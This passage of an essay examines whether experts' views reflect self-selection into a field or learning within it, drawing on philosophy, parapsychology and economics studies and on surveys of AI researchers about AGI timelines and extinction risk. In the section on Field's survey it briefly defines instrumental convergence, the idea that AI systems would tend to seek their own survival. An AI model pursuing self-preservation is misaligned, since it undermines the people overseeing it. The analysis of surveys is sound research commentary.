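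Philosophy of mind is also a broad field, and most people enter it for reasons unrelated to computers. Its members' answers may therefore be a poor guide to the views of the much smaller group who specialise in digital minds. Those specialists are drawn to their field by the question of whether machines could be conscious, much as philosophers of religion are drawn to theirs by the question of whether God exists. The selection effect may well be larger among them than among philosophers of mind, and in the opposite direction.

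### Who answered the survey

More than three quarters of the invited philosophers did not complete the survey, so response bias could affect the results considerably. Bourget and Chalmers did not know what the nonrespondents believed, but they had a database identifying them. They estimated each person's speciality from publications and gender from first names, and compared respondents with everyone invited.

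Specialists in metaphysics, epistemology and related areas were over-represented. Their share of the respondents was 1.54 times their share of the people invited, while for women the ratio was 0.77. Bourget and Chalmers corrected for this by reweighting, which gives less weight to answers from over-represented groups and more to answers from under-represented ones. If they had corrected only for speciality, each answer from these specialists would have counted as about two thirds of an answer (1/1.54 = 0.65).

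After correction, few results moved by more than three points. Support for physicalism fell from 50% to 49%, and belief in God stayed at 19%. The share who thought some current AI systems are conscious rose from 3.3% to 3.9%, and the share who thought some future systems will be conscious fell from 38% to 35%. Only two corrections exceeded five points. The larger reduced the share who thought true contradictions are impossible from 54% to 45%.

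Reweighting corrects the mix of groups, but it assumes that within each group the people who answered think like the people who didn't. Suppose that women who work on the history of philosophy are under-represented, and that the few who did answer are unusually interested in computers. Giving their answers more weight would correct the group's share of the sample but still misrepresent its opinion about machines. Bourget and Chalmers think it likely that biases remain beyond those they could measure. Since 77% of the invited philosophers didn't respond, a 10-point difference in opinion between them and the respondents would put a reported figure off by nearly 8 points.

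Responses to the optional questions suggest that willingness to answer can be related to opinion. Each of the 60 additional questions was compulsory for a random sixth of respondents, and others saw it only if they volunteered to continue. When asked whether they would choose immortality, 37% of the compulsory group said yes, compared with 43% of everyone who saw the question, so volunteers seem to have been more likely to choose it. On current AI systems, the two figures were almost identical. But this comparison covers only people who had already agreed to take the survey, so it can't show how they differ from those who didn't take part.

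### Whether philosophers change their minds

Some of the philosophers surveyed in 2009 answered again in 2020, and as a group their views had hardly changed. Belief in God went from 10.1% to 10.7%, and support for physicalism from 61% to 59%. After Bourget and Chalmers adjusted for shifts in how many people gave none of the listed answers, most changes were less than two percentage points. They say this fits the common impression that philosophers don't often change their views.

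The largest change, about six points, was on the trolley problem, the question of whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Fewer of the repeat respondents were willing to divert it in 2020. Even this change may not reflect eleven years of thought, because answers to the question in the 2020 survey shifted by about 12 points depending on whether a related question came first.

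If professional philosophers change their views so little over eleven years of reading, teaching and arguing, learning after training probably explains little of the gap between specialists and others. Most of the gap must arise earlier, either before people choose a speciality or during their training, so it helps to compare graduate students with faculty.

This result is limited evidence for several reasons. The figures are totals for the group, so if ten people came to believe in God and ten others stopped believing, the figures would show no change. They also combine all specialities, and a specialist might learn a lot about her own subject while her opinions on everything else stay the same. Most of the 30 questions are also old. A professor in 2009 had already heard the main arguments about free will, and a decisive new one was unlikely to appear in the next decade. The evidence about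 AI has changed much faster, so researchers who study it have had more reason to change their minds.

Newcomers can shift a profession's average, as departures can. In 2009, 71% of respondents from leading departments believed in a priori knowledge, or knowledge that doesn't rest on experience (many people think arithmetic is an example). In 2020, the figure for comparable departments was 75%. But among people who answered both surveys, it fell from 74% to 71.5%. Bourget and Chalmers attribute much of the difference between departmental and individual trends to the views of younger philosophers who had not taken the first survey. A similar rise in a forecast among AI researchers, whose field has grown quickly, might come from newcomers rather than from researchers learning something.

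### Scientists and parapsychologists

Surveys of religious belief among scientists raise the same problem. Ecklund and Scheitle studied natural and social scientists at elite research universities. According to Good Authority, a political science website, physicists were the most likely to choose the statement "I do not believe in God," at 41%. Physicists are not specialists on God, so this differs from the specialist effect found among philosophers of religion, but it shows that disciplines can differ in their members' beliefs about matters outside their subject.

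Part of the difference between disciplines came from the kinds of people who enter them. When Ecklund and Scheitle controlled for demographic characteristics, political scientists in particular still stood out, and the summary concludes that self-selection was not the whole story. That may be right, but the evidence for it is weak, because demographic controls don't account for how religious students already are when they choose a subject.

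The parapsychologists in Irwin's survey also rated different kinds of evidence for psi. About four in five found the experiments as a whole strongly or extremely persuasive, which suggests that they were persuaded by what they learned. Personal experience was rated as highly by 53%, but it may have either persuaded them after they entered the field or led them into it, as it did many of the ghost hunters.

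Irwin's respondents largely agreed that psi is real but were divided on other issues, such as whether extra-sensory perception and psychokinesis (moving things with the mind) are a single ability. Philosophers of religion show a similar pattern. More than three quarters of them believe in God, but when they name the strongest argument for his existence, 47% choose the cosmological argument, which reasons from the existence of the world to a cause of it, and 40% the argument from design, with some choosing both. In each field, members agree most about the claim that would have made the field worth entering. Entry selection would produce this pattern, because hardly anyone becomes a parapsychologist because of a theory about how telepathy relates to psychokinesis. But learning could produce it too, since it is often easier to establish that something is real than to work out how it works, as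 when doctors agreed for decades that aspirin relieves pain before anyone could explain why.

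## Studies that separate prior belief from learning

Researchers have tried several ways of finding out what specialists believed before they specialised, mostly with philosophers of religion and economics students.

### Comparing students with professors

If philosophers of religion come to believe in God through their work, professors in the field should believe more often than its graduate students do. The 2009 PhilPapers survey allows a rough check. Of the graduate students specialising in the field, 33 out of 43 (77%) accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 34 out of 47 specialist faculty in leading departments (72%). One possible explanation is that the believers already believed when they entered the field and the work converted hardly anyone.

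The samples are too small to support that conclusion. If two more professors had favoured theism, the groups would have matched. Allowing for chance in the usual way, the true figure for professors could be anywhere from 22 percentage points below the students' to 14 above it, and a rise of 14 points over a career would be a substantial learning effect. Kraay (2013), in *Method and Madness in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy of Religion*, reports that 70 of 101 specialists with doctorates (69%), a wider group than the professors, favoured theism. That is also lower than the students' figure, but chance could explain the difference.

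Other specialities don't settle whether prior belief or learning explains specialists' views either. In metaethics, which asks among other things whether there are objective moral facts, 65% of 116 graduate students thought there were, against 56% of 102 faculty. In decision theory, faculty were more likely than graduate students to say they would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem (19 of 31, against three of nine). This fits the suggestion that decision theorists come to favour two-boxing as they study, but nine students are too few to provide much evidence.

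Even a larger sample could mislead, because professors and students are different people who entered the field decades apart. Most accounts date analytic philosophy of religion from about 1955, according to Kraay, and a few pioneers then trained the next generation. Suppose 60% of today's professors were theists as students and 72% are now. At least 12% of the professors would have become theists since they were students, but comparing professors with today's students, 77% of whom are theists, would hide this.

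Differences in who stays in the field can also hide learning. Kraay says that jobs there are very hard to get and that advisers routinely tell graduate students to play down their interest in religion or give it up. If studying the field raised the number of theists among 100 students from 77 to 85, but only half of the theists and all 15 of the others found posts in leading departments, about 74% of the resulting faculty would be theists. That is close to the original 77%, so it would look as though nobody had learned anything.

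The comparison shows fairly well that most of the gap between these specialists and other philosophers exists by graduate school. Even at the bottom of the margin of error, nearly two thirds of the students were theists. The survey doesn't show whether they became theists in church as children or later in a college seminar.

### Asking specialists how their beliefs changed

A more direct method is to ask experts why they entered their field. De Cruz analysed answers from 139 philosophers of religion, recruited through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, who explained in their own words why they had entered the field and how their religious beliefs had changed. About 44% gave their religious upbringing, identity or experience as a reason for entering, and 33% gave an interest in the philosophical questions. Only ten people, all Christians, said they wanted to defend or spread their faith.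 Non-believers could also have religious motives. One professor had lost her faith, in the end because of an introductory philosophy course, and had been trying ever since to understand what had happened to her.

These answers are good evidence of entry selection, and they may understate it. De Cruz points out that people can't report influences they are unaware of, and that philosophers like to think of themselves as guided by argument.

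Seventeen people reported going from religious belief to nonbelief, and 13 reported the reverse. Of the 33 current atheists and agnostics, 12 had once been believers, while 11 of the 85 current theists had once been atheists or agnostics. These figures don't show that studying religion mainly destroys faith, because there were many more believers to begin with and so more of them could change. The table groups the same figures by starting point. It counts everyone who didn't report switching sides as having always held their present view, and it leaves out 21 people who fit neither group.

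| Earlier view | Now theist | Now atheist or agnostic | Share who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 74 | 12 | 14% |
| Nonbeliever | 11 | 21 | 34% |

Nonbelievers were more than twice as likely as believers to switch. But the number of believers barely changed, from 86 to 85, so changes of mind explain almost none of the theist majority in this sample.

Study may still tend to produce theists. If philosophers in other areas, about 17% of whom are theists, switched at these rates, they would end up about 43% theist, which is well below the specialists' figure. I would not put much weight on the 43%, because it comes from only 32 nonbelievers, and an atheist who chooses to spend years reading about God is probably more open to persuasion than one who doesn't. Some of the changes also happened before people specialised. One man became an atheist after reading Hume in his second year at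 university, and then grew curious about how he had become such an ardent believer.

The survey also misses anyone who lost their faith and then lost interest in the subject, as Blackmore did with parapsychology. Adding ten such people would raise the share of believers who lost their faith from 14% to 23%.

### Rating arguments with belief held fixed

In an earlier survey, De Cruz and Johan De Smedt asked 802 people, most of them philosophers or graduate students in philosophy, to rate the strength of 16 arguments for and against the existence of God. Of these respondents, 271 specialised in religion. The survey also recorded whether respondents believed in God, so De Cruz and De Smedt could compare specialists with non-specialists who shared their belief. Belief strongly predicted most of the ratings. Atheists, for example, rated the arguments against God's existence as stronger than theists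 did. Specialisation had a smaller, separate effect, which can't simply be due to the higher proportion of theists among specialists.

This smaller effect is a better estimate of learning than the raw gap, but it could be too low or too high. The survey measured belief after any learning had taken place. If an atheist studies an argument, finds it convincing and becomes a theist, the comparison groups her with the other theists, and the result leaves out much of the effect of her learning. The estimate could also be too high, because specialists may have been more favorable to such arguments than other theists were, even before they studied them.

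If theists and atheists gave an argument the same rating, an outsider would learn more from that rating than from a count of how many specialists believe in God, because self-selection by belief couldn't distort the rating. Suppose theists rate an argument 4 out of 5 and atheists rate it 2. The average is 3.5 in a field that is three quarters theist and 2.5 in one that is a quarter theist, even though nobody in either field has learned anything. If both groups rate the argument 3.5, the average is 3.5 whatever the mix of theists and atheists.

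A high rating is also stronger evidence of an argument's strength when it comes from someone with a reason to give a low one, such as a theist who is impressed by the argument from evil, which holds that a good and all-powerful God would not allow so much suffering. Still, agreement about an argument's strength would not settle how far the argument should change anyone's credence, and both sides might have learned to respect it from the same textbooks. A theist can also consistently think the argument from evil is strong but outweighed by other arguments.

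Surveys about AI consciousness could use the same method. For example, specialists could rate the argument that a chatbot's talk of pain is little evidence that it feels pain, because it learned from human writing. If people who expect conscious machines and people who don't rated the argument similarly, a reader could rely on those ratings without knowing how the field recruits its members.

### Whether economics attracts selfish people or makes them

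Researchers have studied selection and learning in economics students for decades, usually by testing whether they behave more selfishly than others. Carter and Irons (1991), in *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?*, explained that a difference could arise because people who care a lot about money choose economics or because studying economics changes how people act. In their experiment, one student proposed how to split $10 and another accepted or rejected the split. If it was rejected, neither got anything. Economics students offered less and were willing to accept less. But Carter and Irons wrote that these students are "already different when they begin their study of economics", as quoted in economist Yoram Bauman's literature review, *Are economists selfish?*, on his site Stand-Up Economist.

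*Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) compared how economics majors and other students played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. When players could not exchange promises beforehand, economics majors defected 72% of the time and other students 47%.

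Defection rates were 74% for economics majors and 54% for other students in the first two years of university, and 70% and 40% in the last two. About two thirds of the final 30-point gap was therefore already present in the first two years. The rest appeared because the other students became more cooperative while the economics majors hardly changed, which a study of economics majors alone would have missed.

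These figures compare different people in different years, as did the comparison of graduate students with professors. Frank and colleagues therefore also surveyed the same students in September and December. For instance, they asked students whether they would return a lost envelope containing $100 and whether they expected a stranger to return one. Answers shifted towards dishonesty most often in a microeconomics class whose teacher stressed the prisoner's dilemma, less often in a second microeconomics class, and least often in an astronomy class. The two economics classes had given almost the same average answers in September.

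Following the same people over time removes any constant difference between the groups, but not a difference in how easily they change. Ifcher and Zarghamee note that students who choose economics may be more susceptible to what it teaches, in which case the same lectures might have had little effect on students who hadn't chosen it. The same problem would affect a before-and-after study of people taking a course on AI risk.

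The largest study, *Selfish and Indoctrinated Economists?* (Frey and Meier, 2005), analysed 96,783 real donation decisions by 28,586 students at the University of Zurich. Each semester, students could add a few francs to their fees for a fund for needy students and a fund for foreigners studying there. Economics students gave to at least one fund 62% of the time, and other students did so 69% of the time. Students made their first decision before their first lecture, and at that point the figures were 71% and 75%, according to *Economics is making us greedier*, an article in Quartz.

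Zurich's students took about two years of general economics before choosing between business economics and political economy, the more theoretical option. Frey and Meier could therefore look up how each group had behaved before it chose. Of the future business economists, 61% had given, against 73% of the future political economists. Because this gap existed before the students chose, it is evidence of selection on entry. It also shows why the definition of a field matters, since an average for "economists" would have concealed that the students who went on to study the most economic theory were more likely to give. An average for "AI researchers" might similarly conceal a difference between people who build chatbots and people who study whether chatbots could suffer.

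Frey and Meier compared each student's later decisions with the same student's earlier ones and found no sign that studying economics made people give less. But their estimates contain a hint that the gap between economics students and others widened. Other things being equal, students in other subjects became more willing to give after their first semester, while economics students changed little. This resembles the pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, and it would be an effect of studying economics only if the economics students would otherwise have become more generous too.

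Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, did a similar study at the University of Washington. When registering, students could donate to a left-leaning public interest group and to a group lobbying for lower tuition fees, according to Pacific Standard's *Are People Who Major in Economics More Anti-Social*. Economics majors donated less than other students, and taking economics courses did not seem to reduce their giving further. But among students majoring in something else, those who took economics gave less than those who didn't. Perhaps the economics majors already had the outlook that the courses taught. If AI is similar, a good introduction to the subject might change an outsider's forecast a lot and an enthusiast's hardly at all, and the lack of change in the enthusiast's forecast would not be evidence of how good the arguments were.

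Critics objected that some students may have refused to donate because they disliked the causes. Bauman's review grants that this is possible but finds it implausible given the earlier research. Questionnaires have a related problem. Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024) points out that an economics class might make people more willing to admit selfish motives without making them more selfish. Likewise, someone who joins a group where talk of conscious machines is normal may just become less embarrassed about an opinion she already had.

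### What the newer studies add

More recent studies that follow the same people over time or approximate random assignment have mostly found that training has little effect. Girardi's *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* describes a study at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that compared students in four intermediate microeconomics courses with students in a nutrition course. The economics courses had no significant effect on students' preferences or policy views.

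Chen and colleagues (2021) compared Chinese college applicants whose exam scores just reached or just missed a programme's admission cutoff. These applicants are nearly alike, but only those who reach the cutoff get in, so the comparison comes close to assigning people to a subject at random. *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?* (Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler, 2025) reports that the study found no difference in how economics students and others behaved in games about trust and sharing. This design separates learning from self-selection better than any of the others, though only for students near the cutoff.

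Petersen and colleagues themselves reached a different conclusion, that selection and training contribute roughly equally. They analysed games played in 2010 by 218 students in Berlin, some in their first week and some in their final terms. First-week business students were already about twice as likely as new social work students to keep all the money in a sharing game, and final-term business students were about three times as likely. But the beginners and the finishers were different people, so students dropping out, or a change in who enrolled, could account for some of the apparent training effect. Petersen and colleagues take the similar broad values of the two groups of business students as evidence against that explanation.

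I find the studies that track individuals more convincing, and they suggest that selection explains most of the selfishness of economics students. That conclusion can't be applied directly to forecasts, because selfishness is a preference and a forecast is a belief. Espín and colleagues surveyed more than 500 students and found that economics students were more self-interested than others from their first year. But only the more senior economics students were likelier than other students to think that higher unemployment benefits would make people unwilling to work. The students seem to have been more self-interested before they enrolled, and to have developed the belief about other people later. This study also compared year groups instead of tracking individuals, so the finding needs confirmation, but it is a reason to expect more learning among AI researchers than the donation studies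 alone would suggest.

Beliefs, unlike preferences, can also be correct or incorrect. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) made this point about the lost money in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* If students initially think that 80% of people would return it, and the true figure is much lower, then a course that makes them more cynical has taught them something. Researchers who show that specialists changed their minds after joining a field therefore also need to check whether the new beliefs are more accurate.

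### A study that would settle the matter for AI

The same approach would work for AI if researchers measured beliefs before people chose a career and then followed everyone, including those who did not go into AI. They could ask several thousand first-year students, in computer science, philosophy and unrelated subjects, for their credence that human-level AI will arrive by a given year and that some AI system will have subjective experience by then. They should also ask what the students have already read and seen, since a high credence at 18 may rest on good evidence. They would then repeat the questions every year or two for a decade.

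Suppose the students who later go into AI start with a credence of 40% and the rest start with 25%. Ten years later, the specialists are at 70% and the others at 40%. The specialists' odds were twice the others' at the start (2:3 versus 1:3) and are 3.5 times the others' at the end (7:3 versus 2:3). So a factor of 2 existed before anyone entered the field, and a further factor of 1.75 developed afterwards. If a study followed only the specialists, we couldn't tell how much of their rise came from specialising and how much came from ten years of news that everybody read.

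The study would need to keep surveying people who leave the field, because otherwise selective retention would bias its results. To help separate good arguments from peer pressure, it could ask participants to rate particular arguments, and compare people who happened to join groups with different prevailing views, as Cohen might have if he had gone to Harvard. It should also include questions that can be answered within a year or two, to test whether the specialists' new beliefs are more accurate than their old ones. For consciousness, those questions would be a weak substitute, for the reasons given earlier.

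If one student in 20 went into AI, a sample of 2,000 would produce about 100 specialists. If their opinions varied as much as in the worked example, that would be enough to measure their average starting point to within about 0.2 in log-odds, compared with the head start of 0.53 assumed there. Digital minds is a much smaller field, and the same 2,000 students might produce one or two specialists or none. Researchers would do better to begin with people applying to fellowships and summer schools on the subject. A programme with more suitable applicants than places could choose among the borderline cases by lottery and follow both the winners and the losers. Researchers could then estimate how the programme changes the opinions of people who want to join, but they would still need to compare applicants with people who never applied to learn how the two groups differ from the start.

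The answer would take a decade, but researchers would know the size of the initial gap as soon as the first participants chose their careers. A fellowship could start measuring it this year by adding two questions to its application form, provided that the answers did not affect admission.

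## Surveys of AI researchers about human-level AI

Until someone runs such a study, most of the evidence on AI researchers comes from surveys of their current beliefs. These surveys at least allow comparisons between specialities, and sometimes between respondents and non-respondents.

### Researchers who work on general AI

AI Impacts compared forecasts across specialities in an older collection of predictions. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers in turn expected it sooner than people outside the field, and futurists expected it slightly sooner than AGI researchers. The collection's statements since 2000 include only six from futurists and six from people outside the field, so the comparisons with those groups rest on very few people.

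AI Impacts accepts that expertise could explain this pattern as well as entry selection could. It treats about two decades as the upper limit on the bias, because it sees several reasons for AGI researchers to give early dates and few for them to give late ones. But the bias could be larger if working on AGI teaches people how hard it is. AGI researchers would then have started out even more optimistic than they now appear, and the gap would understate the effect of selection.

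Müller and Bostrom found a smaller gap in their 2012–2013 survey, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They asked four groups by what year machines would have a 50% chance of being able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 |
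| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 |

The AGI group's median was ten years earlier than that of the most cited authors. When asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 46% of the AGI group included whole brain emulation (copying the workings of a brain into a computer), compared with none of the most cited authors. Belief in this approach could easily draw someone to an AGI conference, though people could also pick it up there.

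Unequal response rates affected the combined result. People from the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who replied. The median for all respondents was 2040, the same as for the AGI group alone. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that supplied the first two groups, which probably helps explain why those groups replied more often.

Three of the 28 non-respondents who were pressed for an answer replied, and their answers give only limited reassurance about self-selection. One was from the philosophy conference, where Dreyfus had been a keynote speaker, and two were from the group of most cited authors. All three gave earlier dates than their group's mean, but a few very late answers had pulled the means far above the medians. For the philosophy conference, the mean was 2092 and the median was 2048. The two cited authors also gave earlier dates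 than their group's median, but the reply from the conference was later than its group's median.

Some sceptics did reply, but Müller and Bostrom left their "never" answers out of the averages. Seven respondents ticked "never" for a 50% chance of human-level AI, and 28, about one in six, ticked it for a 90% chance. If "never" had been counted as a very late date, the median for a 90% chance would probably have been later than the reported 2075.

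### The largest surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the second and third surveys in a series that began in 2016. In 2022, 738 researchers who had recently published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences responded, a response rate of 17%. In 2023, the team contacted everyone they could reach who had published the year before at any of six leading venues, and 2,778 people responded, or 15%. They kept answers of "never" in the 2023 results by treating them as 100 million years.

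AI researchers were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group was asked when the same would be true of every occupation.

| Survey | Answers about tasks | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues calculated these dates from three pairs of a year and a probability given by each respondent. They fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The dates are therefore not the middle answers, although people often call them medians. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

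The forecast date for machines that can do all tasks moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Entry selection can hardly explain this, because most of the respondents must have chosen their field before 2022. If a quarter of the 2023 respondents were newcomers, they would have had to expect such machines 52 years sooner than everyone else to lower a simple average by 13 years on their own, which is impossible when everyone else expected them within 40 years. The wider choice of venues doesn't explain the change either, since researchers from the two original conferences gave almost the same date in 2023 as the rest.

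AI researchers change their minds much faster than the philosophers who answered the PhilPapers survey twice. Some may have just followed the mood of their colleagues. But the change seems to have been in the right direction, since Todd found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI experts' more recent forecasts still underestimated the pace of progress, though they were better than superforecasters' forecasts.

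Other results suggest that forecasts also depend on things unrelated to knowledge of AI. In all three surveys, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected human-level AI sooner than those with first degrees from North America. In 2023, the group with degrees from Asia expected it 11 years sooner than everyone else. These researchers publish at the same conferences and can read the same papers, so the difference resembles the one Cohen noticed between Oxford and Harvard. By contrast, Grace and colleagues found no significant relation between forecasts and time in the field, but the comparison included only about 200 people, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

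The wording of the question mattered more than any of these differences. Grace and colleagues asked a random half of respondents in how many years the chance of human-level AI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away, in 2040, in answers to the first version and 34 years away, in 2057, in answers to the second. Forecasts for tasks and for occupations differed by about 70 years, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Adjusting a forecast by ten or twenty years to correct for self-selection would therefore change it no more than asking the question differently. Comparing two groups is also weak evidence about selection unless both answered the same question.

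### How large the response bias could be

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had answered the 2023 survey and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

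Most of these characteristics had no clear relation to forecasts. The main exception for dates was Asia. Correcting for it would move the forecast earlier by less than a year if people in Asia answer like those who studied there. But, like the reweighting in the PhilPapers survey, this can't correct for differences of opinion within each group.

The dispute over response bias has mostly been about the answers to a different question, which asked how likely human-level AI was to have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5%, and 38% of respondents said at least 10%. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the findings on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter, lilly, objected that many researchers aren't worried about AI and may never have opened the survey. She added that some medical journals won't publish surveys with response rates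 below 60%.

Another commenter asked in reply how large the bias would need to be. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the others, the 38% would correspond to only 17% of all those invited. The commenter thought a threefold difference implausible for a survey presented as being about AI progress. The largest demographic difference in response rates, between industry and everyone else, was about 1.6-fold. A difference of that size would lower the 38% to 28% if worried researchers were more likely to respond, or raise it to about 50% if they were less likely to.

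This reply works well for the claim that a substantial minority of AI researchers are worried, but the median of 5% is more sensitive to self-selection. About 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, they would make up only about half of those invited. With any larger difference, the true median would be below 5%, though perhaps not far below.

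AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, which Grace wrote in 2025, gives several reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents received $50 regardless of their views. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering, but few of them can have left because of the question about extinction, which first appeared on the third page. Even if all 492 would have put the risk below 10%, including them would lower the share who put it at 10% or more only from 38% to 32%. The main uncertainty is about the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey.

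AI Impacts' best evidence against self-selection bias comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of advanced AI. Their median for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was also 5%. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to take a survey to promote a view on it, so campaigners probably don't explain the result. But this evidence doesn't account for people like Dreyfus, who decline because they think the subject is foolish. In 2024 Grace invited non-respondents to say why they had declined, and two of the 12 who did so gave reasons of this kind, such as a worry that the results would help those who want to slow AI down. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common such refusals are.

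Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%. As Grace and colleagues note, thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions, but worried people may also think about it more. Their paper also reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. These figures must be wrong or mislabelled, because another table in the paper gives both groups a median of 5% for those outcomes.

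AI Impacts suggests measuring the remaining bias by offering a random group of researchers much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents answer differently. But more money may not attract extra respondents, since Grace has said that an earlier offer of $100 did not raise the response rate.

A fourth survey took place in 2024, but AI Impacts was still describing its results as "coming soon" a year later, so the 2023 figures appear to be the latest in the series. Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey on a different question, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic. Some of the difference may reflect the wording or who answered, rather than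 a change in researchers' views.

### Narrower samples

The 2023 survey recruited from six venues that cover most kinds of AI research, so only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Other surveys have recruited more people with that interest.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of the people he emailed had published at one of the conferences that Grace and colleagues used, but he also wrote to about 100 doctoral students and 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. Most of the AI safety researchers in his sample came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

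| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| People overstate the catastrophic risks of AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

These differences are large, but every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. The differences may therefore reflect one fellowship more than the speciality.

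Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field suggests that unfamiliarity may cause some of the scepticism. But worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, so the correlation could also reflect who chooses to learn about it.

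His survey included an experiment in which he randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely moved, and he found no clear difference between the texts. This is weak evidence that arguments about AI risk don't easily persuade researchers who haven't sought them out. Only 87 people continued past the reading, and it took less than five minutes, while a specialist may spend years on the subject.

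At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, organisers asked participants about AGI and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. Half of their median dates fell between about 2032 and 2037. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The summit's answers were earlier and much closer together.

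Selection could explain why the attendees' dates are both early and close together. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 has little reason to spend a career preparing for it, and someone worried about the harms of present-day AI would probably identify as an AI ethicist and attend a different meeting. If only people with early dates attend, their dates will be close together. But shared knowledge could also produce agreement, and the attendees answered more than two years later, after a great deal of progress, which could explain the earlier dates.

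A more recent forecast was made only a few months after the summit, which removes most of the difference in timing. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050 in April and May 2026. Lee says the panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a human. This standard is demanding, so a difference in definitions could explain part of the gap of well over a decade between the two forecasts.

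The audience of the Harvard talk in March 2026 was even more extreme. Nate Soares spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 89 people answered the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, reports that before the talk, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similar was in the 40–60% range. The comparable median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. The means were somewhat closer, at 50.5% and 16.2%.

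Few people would go to a talk with that title without some interest in the danger, but the Harvard poll also differed from the survey of AI researchers in other ways. The Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which excludes the chance that governments step in. Respondents chose from seven ranges, whereas the AI researchers typed in a number. The middle range was 40–60%, "roughly a coin flip", which is an attractive choice for anyone with no idea of the answer. Most of the audience weren't AI researchers, and they answered after more than two further years of AI progress.

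Another of the Harvard questions allows a cleaner comparison because other polls had used the same wording. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Wording can't explain these gaps, but opinion may have shifted since those polls, and only four of the 89 people in the audience sample were undergraduates.

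Before the talk, audience members who had read a great deal about the subject gave no higher estimates than those who had read little. This suggests that people came because they were worried, and that their worry didn't come from knowing more, although newcomers who attend such an event are probably more worried than most newcomers. The hour of argument and discussion raised the mean estimate by about six percentage points, which is small compared with the 34-point difference between this audience and the AI researchers. The increase came mainly from people less familiar with the arguments. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

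### Who publishes a forecast

Most people see AI predictions in books, interviews and headlines rather than in surveys of AI researchers, and these sources filter the predictions further. For instance, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) ran in November 2026 under a headline saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. An expert who still expected it in 2060 would have had trouble getting news coverage.

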